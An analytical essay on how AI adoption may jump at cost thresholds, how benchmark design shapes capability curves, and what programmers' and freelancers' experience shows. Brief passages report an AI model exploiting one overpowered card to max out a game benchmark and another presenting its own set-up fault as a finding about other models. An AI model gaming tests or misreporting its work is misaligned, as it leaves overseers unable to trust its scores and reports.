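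They prove that this pattern is general. While the arrangement stays the same, further improvements in AI bring diminishing gains. When the best arrangement changes, the marginal gain never falls and normally jumps up. The minimum cost never jumps, because the old and new arrangements cost the same at the switch. The size of the jump in marginal gain depends on the scale for α, which is as arbitrary as any other scale of capability, but the changes in arrangement don't depend on it.

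The order of the steps matters too. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that don't. If the steps alternate, the cheapest plan uses no AI and takes 28 units. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, the firm chains them and the total falls to about 24. AI's average success rate over the four steps would be the same in both cases. They also define a fragmentation index, which is lower when the steps AI does reliably are side by side. They prove that the index always lies between 0.125 and 1.25 times the cost of the best plan. The bound is loose, but the firm can use it to estimate that cost without solving the full problem.

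Over a longer period, firms can also change how they divide work into jobs. In this part of the model, a job's wage reflects all the skills it needs, so broad jobs are expensive, while narrow ones lose time to handovers. AI reduces the skill a worker needs for the steps it takes over, which makes broad jobs cheaper. It also shortens each handover, which favours narrow jobs. Demirer and colleagues do not predict which effect will be stronger.

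### Tests on existing workflows

Demirer and colleagues tested the model on two collections of workflows. One is the O\*NET catalogue, where they treated each occupation as a workflow and had GPT-5-mini put its tasks in order. The other is a set of 525 business processes from the American Productivity & Quality Center, whose members recorded the steps in the order they perform them. The labels for which tasks people do with AI come from Anthropic's data on Claude conversations. The researchers applied these labels to the business processes by matching similar descriptions.

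- **Runs of AI steps.** Steps that people do with AI sit next to each other more often than chance would produce. The average run is 1.45 steps long in O\*NET and 1.16 in the business processes, both longer than when the researchers shuffled the steps at random.
- **Neighbours.** They compared similar tasks in different occupations. A task was 11 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task just before or after it was, and 4 to 6 points more likely after they controlled for the type of occupation or activity. Tasks two places away made no clear difference after those controls.
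- **Fragmentation.** In the business processes, workflows with more scattered AI-suited steps used AI less, even when the share of such steps was the same. In O\*NET the estimated effect was close to zero. Demirer and colleagues suggest that an order guessed by a language model is too noisy to reveal it, which is reasonable but also convenient.

They call these results associations, not causal effects. Neighbouring tasks may resemble each other, for instance because both involve the same documents, and the controls only partly account for this. The labels also don't distinguish AI steps that a person checked from steps that nobody checked, so two neighbouring AI steps may be two separate requests with two separate checks. All the tests compare different workflows at one time instead of following a workflow as AI improves, so they could not have shown a sudden reorganisation.

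*Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) also describes costs falling smoothly until AI quality crosses a threshold, after which the division of work changes abruptly. It doesn't count as separate support because it uses the same model, which Immorlica helped create. The chapter also suggests that firms use an algorithm instead of a manager's judgement to find the cheapest arrangement of work, because the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of steps. For a fixed job, Demirer and colleagues show that the running time of this search grows only with the square of the number of steps.

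### O-ring automation

Lumpy adoption can also arise without chains. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) builds on the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring job, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so doing one task badly reduces the value of the rest.

In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas models a worker who divides h hours evenly among n tasks, where the quality of each task is proportional to the time it gets. The firm can rent a machine that does one task at a fixed quality θ for a price r. If the firm automates k tasks, the worker does the remaining tasks better because she has h/(n − k) hours for each one instead of h/n. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus effect. Because of it, a machine somewhat worse than the worker at a task can still raise the quality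 of the whole job.

This example shows why firms may automate several tasks at once. Suppose a job has four tasks and produces £100 of output a day, and output is proportional to the time the worker spends on each task. A machine that does one task as well as the worker did before any automation costs £150 a day. With one machine, the worker has a third more time for each of the other three tasks, so output rises to (4/3)³ × £100, or £237. After rent the firm keeps £87, less than it had before. With two machines, the worker has twice the time for each remaining task, so output rises to £400 and the firm keeps £100, the same as with no machines. If the machines then get even slightly better, the firm will go straight from renting none to renting two, and its output will quadruple while its profit barely changes.

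The effect is this large only because quality is assumed to rise in proportion to time without limit, which is true of few real tasks. A bookkeeper who spends a whole day matching one bank statement won't do it eight times better than she would in an hour. With a weaker focus effect, or cheaper machines, firms might well adopt one tool at a time.

In the chaining model, steps must be consecutive to share a check, but in Gans and Goldfarb's account, tasks affect each other wherever they fall in the day because they compete for the same hours. Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* (2026) describes a third connection, in which doing one task makes a person better at related ones. Automating the first few related tasks adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing them to stay good at the others, and automating the others adds more. In all three cases, the benefit of automating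 a task depends on which other tasks AI can already do, so a forecaster would need to know how the tasks affect each other as well as how well AI does each one.

Adoption is more gradual in other models. In *The Directions of Technical Change*, Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026) assume that supervising AI takes time from the worker's own tasks. She starts using a tool at one threshold and uses it for everything at a higher one. Between the two, it is best to use it for part of the work, so each worker's use can grow gradually. But Koren et al. also find that near the first threshold, a small gain in capability makes many more kinds of tool worth adopting.

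### Why firms may still change slowly

All of these models assume that firms switch as soon as it saves them anything. But the saving is zero at the break-even point, so even a small cost or effort of changing delays the switch. If the bookkeeper changes her routine only for a saving of at least 20%, she starts using AI when it succeeds 31% of the time instead of 25%, and she stops checking the matched entries at 62.5% instead of 50%. The time she spends on the job then falls at once, from 80 minutes to 64 at the first change and from 32 to about 26 at the second. With a delay, the switch comes later, and the benefit jumps along with the way the job is done.

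Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds something similar in how tasks are divided between jobs. As technology improves smoothly, the best division shifts noticeably, but firms save very little by adopting it. He expects abrupt reorganisation mainly where a machine has a standard interface that lets firms split a job cleanly, or where the number of jobs changes.

Firms also need to know that they have reached the threshold. In Lijo's example, a firm that wants 95% confidence that errors are rare enough to stop checking needs 352 audited drafts in a row without an error, all on the same kind of work. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) derives how many expert evaluations are enough to certify that AI meets an organisation's quality standard. The number is inversely proportional to the square of the margin by which the AI beats the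 standard, so halving the margin quadruples the evaluations needed. Firms therefore need the most evaluations just past the threshold, where the margin is smallest.

The tasks in a job may also be hard to separate. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* describes a customer-service firm in Hangzhou that has used its own specialised model for two years and still needs human agents. Nobody can tell in advance which routine call will turn delicate, and a senior manager there thought that switching between AI and people would cost too much. The essay adds that banks, regulators and clients want a person to hold responsible, and a better success rate doesn't meet that need. In Garicano, Li and Wu's formal version of the argument, *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, AI's effect on an occupation depends on how much it costs to separate the tasks AI can do from the rest. This seems the strongest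 objection to expecting sudden change in most office jobs, because the models above either ignore that cost or treat it as a fixed handover time.

AT&T's replacement of its telephone operators with automatic switching suggests how slow this can be. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) studied it in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. The operators' work interacted with many other parts of the business, and automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets, so it spread as the equipment improved or service areas grew. Changing over an exchange was abrupt for its operators, but the change across the company was gradual because exchanges of different sizes became profitable to automate at different times.

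Even quick changes in individual tasks may add little to total output at first. Jones and Tonetti fit a model of automation to historical data and project that faster growth from automation will make output only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would otherwise be. In their model, the tasks still done by people limit the gains from automating the others. The projection would be too low if AI took over tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

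Even when a job is automated gradually, the worker may lose it suddenly. Imas argues that if automating a task costs $10 million in software and reorganisation, a firm has far more reason to pay when the task is the last one in a job than when a person would still be needed for 19 others, because automating the last task saves the whole salary. A reader commenting on the essay concluded that such workers would become more and more valuable until their last task was automated, and then suddenly lose their jobs. This is a conjecture. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans lists evidence that adoption happens in sudden jumps among the data researchers still need to collect, along with records of how workers spend their time before and after AI arrives.

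## How the choice of tasks and scoring rule shapes the curve

A firm that wants to know when AI will reach its break-even rate usually has little evidence except published benchmark curves. The slope of such a curve depends on how fast the models improve and on how many of the tasks its designers chose are near the limit of what current models can do.

### The same models on two benchmarks

Suppose five successive models have capabilities of 140, 145, 150, 155 and 160, and each passes every task with a threshold below its capability. Two designers each write 100 tasks with thresholds between 140 and 160. One writes mostly easier tasks and the other mostly harder ones.

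| Model's capability | 140 | 145 | 150 | 155 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the mostly easier tasks | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Score on the mostly harder tasks | 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |

Each model gained five points over the previous one, but the first chart shows progress slowing with every release and the second shows it speeding up.

Designers put most thresholds slightly beyond the current frontier because a benchmark that every model passes, or every model fails, cannot rank the models. New benchmarks therefore tend to start near zero and climb steeply as the next few releases pass many closely spaced thresholds. For example, ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which built it, reported that frontier models scored under 1% at its launch in March 2026. By October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score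 of 99.9% for the model of that name. The thresholds of these puzzles must lie within a range of capability that the best models crossed in about half a year.

A benchmark's scores also depend on which fields it covers. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) describe a benchmark covering 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and quantitative trading. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors, so they consider it a mistake to choose tasks by each industry's share of the economy. They deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%, and changes in that score over the next year won't reflect results from insurance work.

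### The Y-axis problem

Some critics of benchmark charts call this difficulty the Y-axis problem. The shape of a curve means something only if equal steps up the vertical axis stand for equal amounts of progress. On a temperature scale, a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as one from 20 to 30, but equal increases in the share of tasks passed generally don't represent equal progress. That share can show that one model is probably better than another, or that some model has now passed a particular task, but not that progress is accelerating or that a model scoring 50% is halfway to mastering the subject.

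FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, has about 300 problems in its main set. If a new model scores 20 percentage points higher than the last, it has solved about 60 more problems. A better training method may have improved its mathematics in general, or it may have learned one technique that all 60 problems needed. The chart would look the same either way, so a forecaster would have to read the problems to find out which had happened.

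Even the ranking can depend on the designers. Suppose one model solves 40% of the lower tiers and 20% of the hardest tier, while another solves 60% and 5%. The second model leads by 32.5% to 30% if the two groups count equally. If the hardest tier counts twice as much, it trails by 23% to 27%. (GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier, according to OpenAI, so that tier can no longer do much to separate it from a better model.)

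A single trick can raise a benchmark score, as happened with Epoch AI's EBR-bench, which has models play the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly to see whether they learn from experience. In July 2026, frontier models showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and scored far below expert players. In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch then banned the card. Someone who saw only the scores could have taken the jump for a breakthrough in learning from experience.

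### Time and money as units

One alternative is to measure progress in units that mean something outside the benchmark, such as the length of task a model can complete, the money it earns, or the share of real jobs it can do. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt. Because METR fits success against task length, adding more one-hour tasks to its suite should not by itself lengthen any model's horizon, though it would change a plain pass rate.

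An extra minute of time horizon may not always represent the same gain in capability. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If every minute counted equally, that single release would have added more capability than all previous AI progress. Measured in doublings, the gain is 1.3, which is more believable. But doublings may not be equal steps either, because Nguyen and Fithian found that task length hardly predicts difficulty between about 2 and 30 minutes.

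The exponential growth may also come partly from the way METR's human completion times increase with difficulty. When a problem gets somewhat harder, the time a person needs often multiplies, because they have to learn something first or they try approaches that fail. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, a model whose skill improves steadily will have an exponentially growing time horizon. Both descriptions would fit the same results, and a forecaster can't tell from the time horizon alone which to prefer.

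Measuring progress in money avoids some of this, since what customers pay for an upgrade shows roughly what it is worth to them. But payments come late, and they also depend on competition and how quickly firms reorganise. The share of real work that AI can do is easier to interpret if the sample of work is fair, though someone still has to decide when a piece of work counts as done.

### Partial credit on Epoch's own work

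Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks in five areas:

- graphic design
- short research reports
- interactive data tools
- research on AI data centres
- research design

Each model had its own workspace and Google account and received about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch graded the work by hand against a rubric of what it would expect from an employee. The score is the share of rubric items the output satisfied, and 100% means Epoch could safely automate the task.

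The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes 65% as a failed task, because an employee who submitted such work would have had it rejected or sent back for revision. The November results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) were similar. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, but none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. If Epoch had counted only tasks that met the standard, all six would have scored zero and the gap between the top two would have disappeared.

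As with exact-match marking of arithmetic, partial credit can rise a long way before a model passes any tasks. If a task has 20 independent, equally hard rubric items and passing requires all of them, a model that satisfies 65% of the items on average passes about once in 5,500 attempts. At 82%, it passes 2% of the time, and at 97%, 54%.

Real rubric items differ in difficulty, and Hong and colleagues suspect that models may be satisfying the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models instead of a fault in its own set-up. A research manager would probably care more about that mistake than about several satisfied items elsewhere in the report. If most of the missing 35% depends on this kind of judgement, scores could rise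 much more slowly from here.

The standard for success is also a choice. In the November test, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but not as well as Epoch expects of its employees. A client who normally hires contractors for this work could reasonably call the task automated. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so AI graders might have reported more success than Epoch's staff did.

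Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. This makes it a little less surprising that models fail every task on the test. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail, even while its designers hand over more and more of their work to models. To follow that change, a reader would need the number of removed tasks as well as the average score.

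### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index gives no partial credit. It contains 240 real freelance projects, including 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with a paid professional's work on the same project. The score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

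When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or 6 projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. In the same table, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

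Roughly 93 of the 240 projects, net, went from failing to passing in 13 months, and their thresholds must lie between the best agent of October 2025 and Fable 5.2. A logistic curve through the first and last scores would take about 17 months to climb from 10% to 90%, while the MIT group's office tasks would take almost 11 years at their measured pace. If success rates on the freelance projects all rise about equally steeply, each must rise at least as fast as the average, so the typical project should go from mostly failing to mostly passing within a year and a half.

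Some of that speed comes from the set-up around the model. The Center for AI Safety paired its newer models with stronger scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it through a long job, and Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at high effort. Whether the model or the software improved won't matter to a client who wants a finished animation, but it should matter to a forecaster, because better scaffolding can raise the score without any change in the model, and those gains may not continue at the same rate.

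A single automation rate doesn't show which projects passed. The 99 that did could be spread evenly across fields, or they could include nearly all the data analysis and web apps and almost no architecture. The rate also doesn't show whether the 141 failures are one correction away from acceptable or nowhere near it. That difference matters to the freelancers who do this work, because a client can hire someone to fix a nearly finished job for much less than the price of the whole project.

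### Joining benchmarks into one index

A composite index can outlast any single benchmark. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* treats each benchmark as one question in a large exam and uses item response theory to place models and benchmarks on the same scale. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability, α is the benchmark's steepness, and D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%. Epoch estimates all three together from the scores it has collected, so it can place two models on the same scale even if only one was tested on an old benchmark, as long as results from other models link them. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results for each model.

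Suppose two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 150, but one has α = 0.2 and the other has α = 0.05. A model that improves from 145 to 155 goes from 27% to 73% on the first and from 44% to 56% on the second. The index records the same ten-point gain from either benchmark, which corrects for much of the distortion that the designers introduced. It also corrects for saturation, since Epoch gives little weight to scores near 0% or 100%, which are poor evidence of which model is better.

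Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This equivalence depends on Epoch's assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. A different S-shape could fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. The order of the models would hardly change, but the distances between them might, and judging whether progress is speeding up requires those distances.

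Steady gains on the index can also mean exponential growth on another scale. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would be about four doublings, or a 16-fold increase in task length.

Combining many benchmarks does not remove the influence of their designers. Epoch's index started rising faster in about 2024, when developers introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Designers were also releasing many new benchmarks in mathematics and coding, the subjects that suited those models best. An analysis of Epoch's fitted values found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Some of the acceleration could therefore come from a shift in what the index measures, and adding more benchmarks of the same kind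 would not show whether it does.

The index smooths away differences between kinds of work more than anything else. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gave GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the index's mathematics benchmarks, but scored 164 to Fable's 167 on software engineering, so a programmer who chose by the overall score would have picked the model with the weaker software results. Mantell and Stewart list the overall scores as 169 and 166 by late October. Epoch refits the whole scale as results arrive, so a model's score can change when the model hasn't. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the index, despite the 17-point gap between them on Epoch's own work.

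Epoch AI publishes some of the detail that the single index number hides. For each benchmark, it plots models' actual scores against the scores that the index predicts. The plot for Earthborne Rangers, for example, shows which models play better or worse than their general capability implies. A user whose task closely resembles one of the benchmarks would learn more from the gap between a model's actual and predicted scores on it than from the model's position on the index.

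Accuracy can also be uneven within a single benchmark. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measures how evenly a model's accuracy is spread across a benchmark's subject areas, which it calls harmony, for five families of models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. Biology dominates ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and can hide weak results in physics, chemistry and geography. If biology made up 80% of such a test, a model with 95% accuracy in biology and 45% in everything else would score 85%. Raising its accuracy in the other subjects to 70% would be a large improvement for a physics teacher but would add only five points to the score.

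## Software and freelance work: where usefulness seemed to jump

Programmers reported that AI agents became far more useful within a few weeks at the end of 2025, and freelance translators lost work within about two months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The models' benchmark scores are dated too, so we can check whether they jumped at the same times.

### Programmers' accounts of late 2025

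A coding agent is an AI model that can read and edit a programmer's files, run the code and keep correcting it. Andrej Karpathy, a former AI researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He acknowledged "a number of asterisks" but said that programming had changed specifically in December, not gradually.

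The remark is less of a reversal than The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* suggests. When Karpathy told a podcast in October 2025 that agents "just don't work", he was describing an agent that could replace an employee or an intern, with a lasting memory and the ability to use a computer. Willison noted at the time that this was a different definition of an agent, and that good coding agents were "here already". Karpathy's complaint about coding agents was narrower. He said they wrote routine code well but were "net unhelpful" on nanochat, his program of about 8,000 lines for training a small chatbot, because they kept mistaking its unusual code for the standard approach.

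His working habits are a better guide to how fast things changed. According to The Decoder, he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left 20% to agents, and in December the shares were reversed. By March 2026 he had built a system in which an agent runs hundreds of experiments on training nanochat, the same program agents had been unhelpful with five months earlier. The work isn't quite the same, because a measured training result is easier to check than a program's design.

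Karpathy said that, more than speeding him up, agents let him take on projects that had not been worth the effort before and work on code he did not know enough to write. He also warned that they made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do, so anyone whose code mattered should "watch them like a hawk". Like the bookkeeper just past her first break-even rate, he had handed over most of the work but still checked it.

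Others described the same weeks in similar terms. Willison wrote on 4 January 2026 that the models had become "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", which is close to a definition of a steep task threshold. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, quotes the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz calling the November and December releases "the tipping point". Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, made few public code contributions in the summer and autumn of 2025, but they picked up from December.

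These accounts are less independent than they look. Willison's January post names GPT-5.2 as a November release, but OpenAI released it on 11 December. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on the software engineer Martin Fowler's site, quotes Willison and makes the same mistake. Its author recalls writing a last line of code by hand "sometime in late 2025", without realising at the time that it was the last. People who date a change afterwards, partly from one another's accounts, probably make it seem more sudden than it was.

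*An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, by a programmer who uses OpenAI's Codex on a research project, describes a more gradual change. Agents improved greatly in summer 2025 and again in December and January. They helped with about 20% of the author's coding effort in August and about 60% by the time of writing. One feature that would normally have taken two months took four days, though the author adds that things "are not always that rosy".

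Agents had also spread widely before December. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15% to 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents by mid-October 2025, and that the share was growing steeply. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of 128,018 projects, puts the share at 22% to 29%. Some of these projects contain only a few commits (saved changes) made with an agent, so the figures show that people were trying agents, which is much lighter use than Karpathy's 80%.

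### The scores in the same months

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of general capability has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. The table compares the models of late 2025 with that trend.

| Model | Released in 2025 | Index | Trend line on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August | 144.4 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September | 146.9 | 152.1 |
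| GPT-5.1 | 13 November | 149.6 | 153.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November | 153.1 | 154.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 150.0 | 154.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December | 153.3 | 155.0 |

None of these models was above the line. Opus 4.5, which programmers praised most, was level with GPT-5, a model three and a half months older. Someone who watched only the index would have had no reason to expect anything unusual in December.

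The index covers many subjects, so it could have missed a jump in software alone. METR's time horizon is closer to programmers' work because it comes mostly from software tasks. In January 2026 METR put the horizon at 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and at that pace a model released when Opus 4.5 was would have reached about 380 minutes. Opus 4.5 was a little below the trend, although its confidence interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes. METR later corrected the 320-minute estimate to 293. In November METR had called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, "an on-trend improvement" on GPT-5. The larger step came with Opus 4.6 in February, after Karpathy had already changed how he worked.

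Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes of pace by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, including Epoch's own index and METR's horizons, and testing how well each curve predicted the results of later models. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and a slower one for the rest, best described three of the measures. This puts the change of pace in autumn 2024, more than a year before the December date Karpathy gave. The date is uncertain, because several steadily accelerating curves also predicted well and few models had come out since December to test a later one.

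The autumn releases were therefore on trend, but an ordinary step can still change how someone works. If success rates fall with task length as steeply as METR's data showed for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, going from a 214-minute to a 320-minute horizon raises the success rate on a three-and-a-half-hour task from 50% to 60%. For the many programmers who use one company's models, the step was bigger. On METR's older set of tasks, the horizon rose from 114 minutes for Opus 4.1 in August to 289 for Opus 4.5 in November. By the same calculation, the success rate on a task of just under two hours would have risen from 50% to about 72%. A programmer whose break-even rate was 65% would have had good reason to start giving such tasks to the model.

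Changes on particular tasks may have been larger. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a programmer's usual work resembled the tasks GPT-5 always failed, a slightly better model could have turned many of those failures into successes.

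METR's tests may also overstate how well models do real work. Its tasks are self-contained, and a program checks the result. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead. A model might therefore pass two-hour tests, as OpenAI's o3 did about half the time in April 2025, well before a programmer would trust it with two hours of work on an existing program. Gradual progress on the tests would then carry over to real projects some months later, and the scores would not show when.

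### METR's controlled trials

Programmers' impressions of their own speed can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 developers, who had an average of five years' experience on the mature projects they worked on. The developers chose 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each. When it was, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

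Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time for a task by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The trial also shows that scores can rise a long way without making a group of workers faster. METR's time horizon rose 17-fold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers who knew their projects well were still slower with AI after that increase. A newcomer to the same code would take much longer by hand, so they would have a lower break-even rate and might have gained. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown, including the size and quality standards of the projects.

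METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. METR (2026) reports that with AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, and METR did not report results by month, so the trial can't show whether anything changed in December.

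*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI-assisted programming, says this follow-up left the original group's estimate essentially unchanged. That looks like a misreading. METR describes the new result as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to mistake for a slowdown, but it also says its raw results show some evidence of faster work.

METR doesn't trust its own new estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse. Some developers ran several agents at once and had trouble saying how long any one task had taken.

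When developers withhold tasks from a trial, it can miss most of the gain from AI. Suppose they withhold one task in five, and AI would have cut the time for those by 60%. If it cuts the time for the other four by 4%, the true saving is about 15%, but the trial measures 4%. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data "very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The refusals are also some evidence that AI was useful, since developers were turning down money to avoid working without it, but they don't show how much time it saved. METR saw refusals increase over the course of 2025 rather than all at once in December.

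In early 2026 METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, about how much AI increased the value of their work and how much longer the same tasks would have taken without it. According to Clawdbytes (2026), the median respondent said AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable in March 2026, compared with a remembered 1.3 times in March 2025, and reported a threefold gain in speed. Value may have risen less than speed because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do, such as making an interactive dashboard for their data. Respondents reported a gain for March 2025, in the middle of the period when METR's first trial measured a slowdown. They were different people doing different work, but the trial makes these self-reported gains hard to trust. Even if they are accurate, a rise from 1.3 to between 1.4 and 2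 is much smaller than a change from "didn't work" to "work".

A team may lose part of what its individual programmers gain from agents. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 the individual gains had persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change had all grown several times faster than those gains. A programmer could therefore be right that agents had become useful to her, even though her colleagues were spending longer checking her code.

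### Other explanations for December

Better tools around the models could account for part of the change. *November Inflection* credits Opus 4.5 "coupled with the Claude Code harness", the software Anthropic built around its models for coding work. METR's tests may miss such gains because METR runs the models in a set-up of its own choosing. The set-up can affect the results. When METR moved its tests to a different system, Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, though some of that increase is noise. But programmers had used Claude Code for much of 2025, so the tool alone doesn't explain why they noticed a difference in December.

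A good way to check the work may matter more than the tool. In March 2026 Lütke used an agent to speed up Liquid, a Shopify program that many people had worked on for years. The agent ran about 120 experiments, kept 93 changes and made the program 53% faster on its benchmarks. Willison points out that Liquid had 974 automated tests and that this would not have been possible without them. When a test suite can reject bad attempts without taking the programmer's time, the break-even rate is very low. Teams with good tests would therefore have found agents useful earlier.

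The price of Anthropic's best model fell in the same week that its capability rose. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, called the new price of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written "a big relief", since earlier Opus models had cost a lot more. The price probably matters little to a professional, because the $50 that METR paid for an hour's work buys two million written tokens. But the lower price could have led people who had been using a cheaper model to use Anthropic's best one routinely, and they would then have noticed a larger improvement than the release alone brought. The price cut does not explain the praise for OpenAI's models.

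Some people may have tried agents again after giving up on them. Steady improvement from spring to December would look like a jump to anyone who had stopped using agents in between. This can't explain Karpathy's experience, since he used agents in October and November, but it could explain that of many programmers who agreed with him. The end-of-year holidays also gave people time to learn a new way of working, and their accounts don't show how much of the change came from that rather than from a better model.

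Memory is the hardest of these to rule out. On the day Opus 4.5 came out, Willison wrote in the title of his post that evaluating new models is increasingly difficult, and he didn't write of an inflection point until January. Either he needed weeks of use to see what had changed, or he saw a clear dividing line only once others were describing one too. Karpathy's switch from 20% to 80% is harder to attribute to memory, because he described it within weeks and was reporting what he did, not how much time he saved.

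Three things together are enough to explain the reports without a jump in capability, and the scores show no sign of one. Users of one company's models got a moderately larger improvement than usual, a model was worth using even at a low success rate where tests were good, and the accounts became somewhat more dramatic as people retold them.

### Translators and web developers after ChatGPT

Evidence from freelance work is especially valuable because it consists of transactions rather than recollections. *AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) compared the work histories of freelancers on a large online platform from May to October 2022 with those from January to October 2023. It left out November and December 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

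They used a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change in one group and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that the event should not have affected. The comparison group was freelancers in construction design, a field that earlier research ranked among the least exposed to ChatGPT. They matched each translator or web developer with a construction designer who had similar experience, pay and ratings. Before ChatGPT's release, the groups followed similar trends.

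Qiao and colleagues estimate that after ChatGPT's release, translators took on 9.0% fewer jobs and earned 29.7% less, while web developers took on 6.4% more jobs and earned 66.5% more. Both changes were already visible in January 2023, about two months after the release. The web developers' gain then stayed about the same, but the translators' loss gradually grew by more than half by the autumn. The researchers think it kept growing because employers needed time to find out whether ChatGPT could replace a translator.

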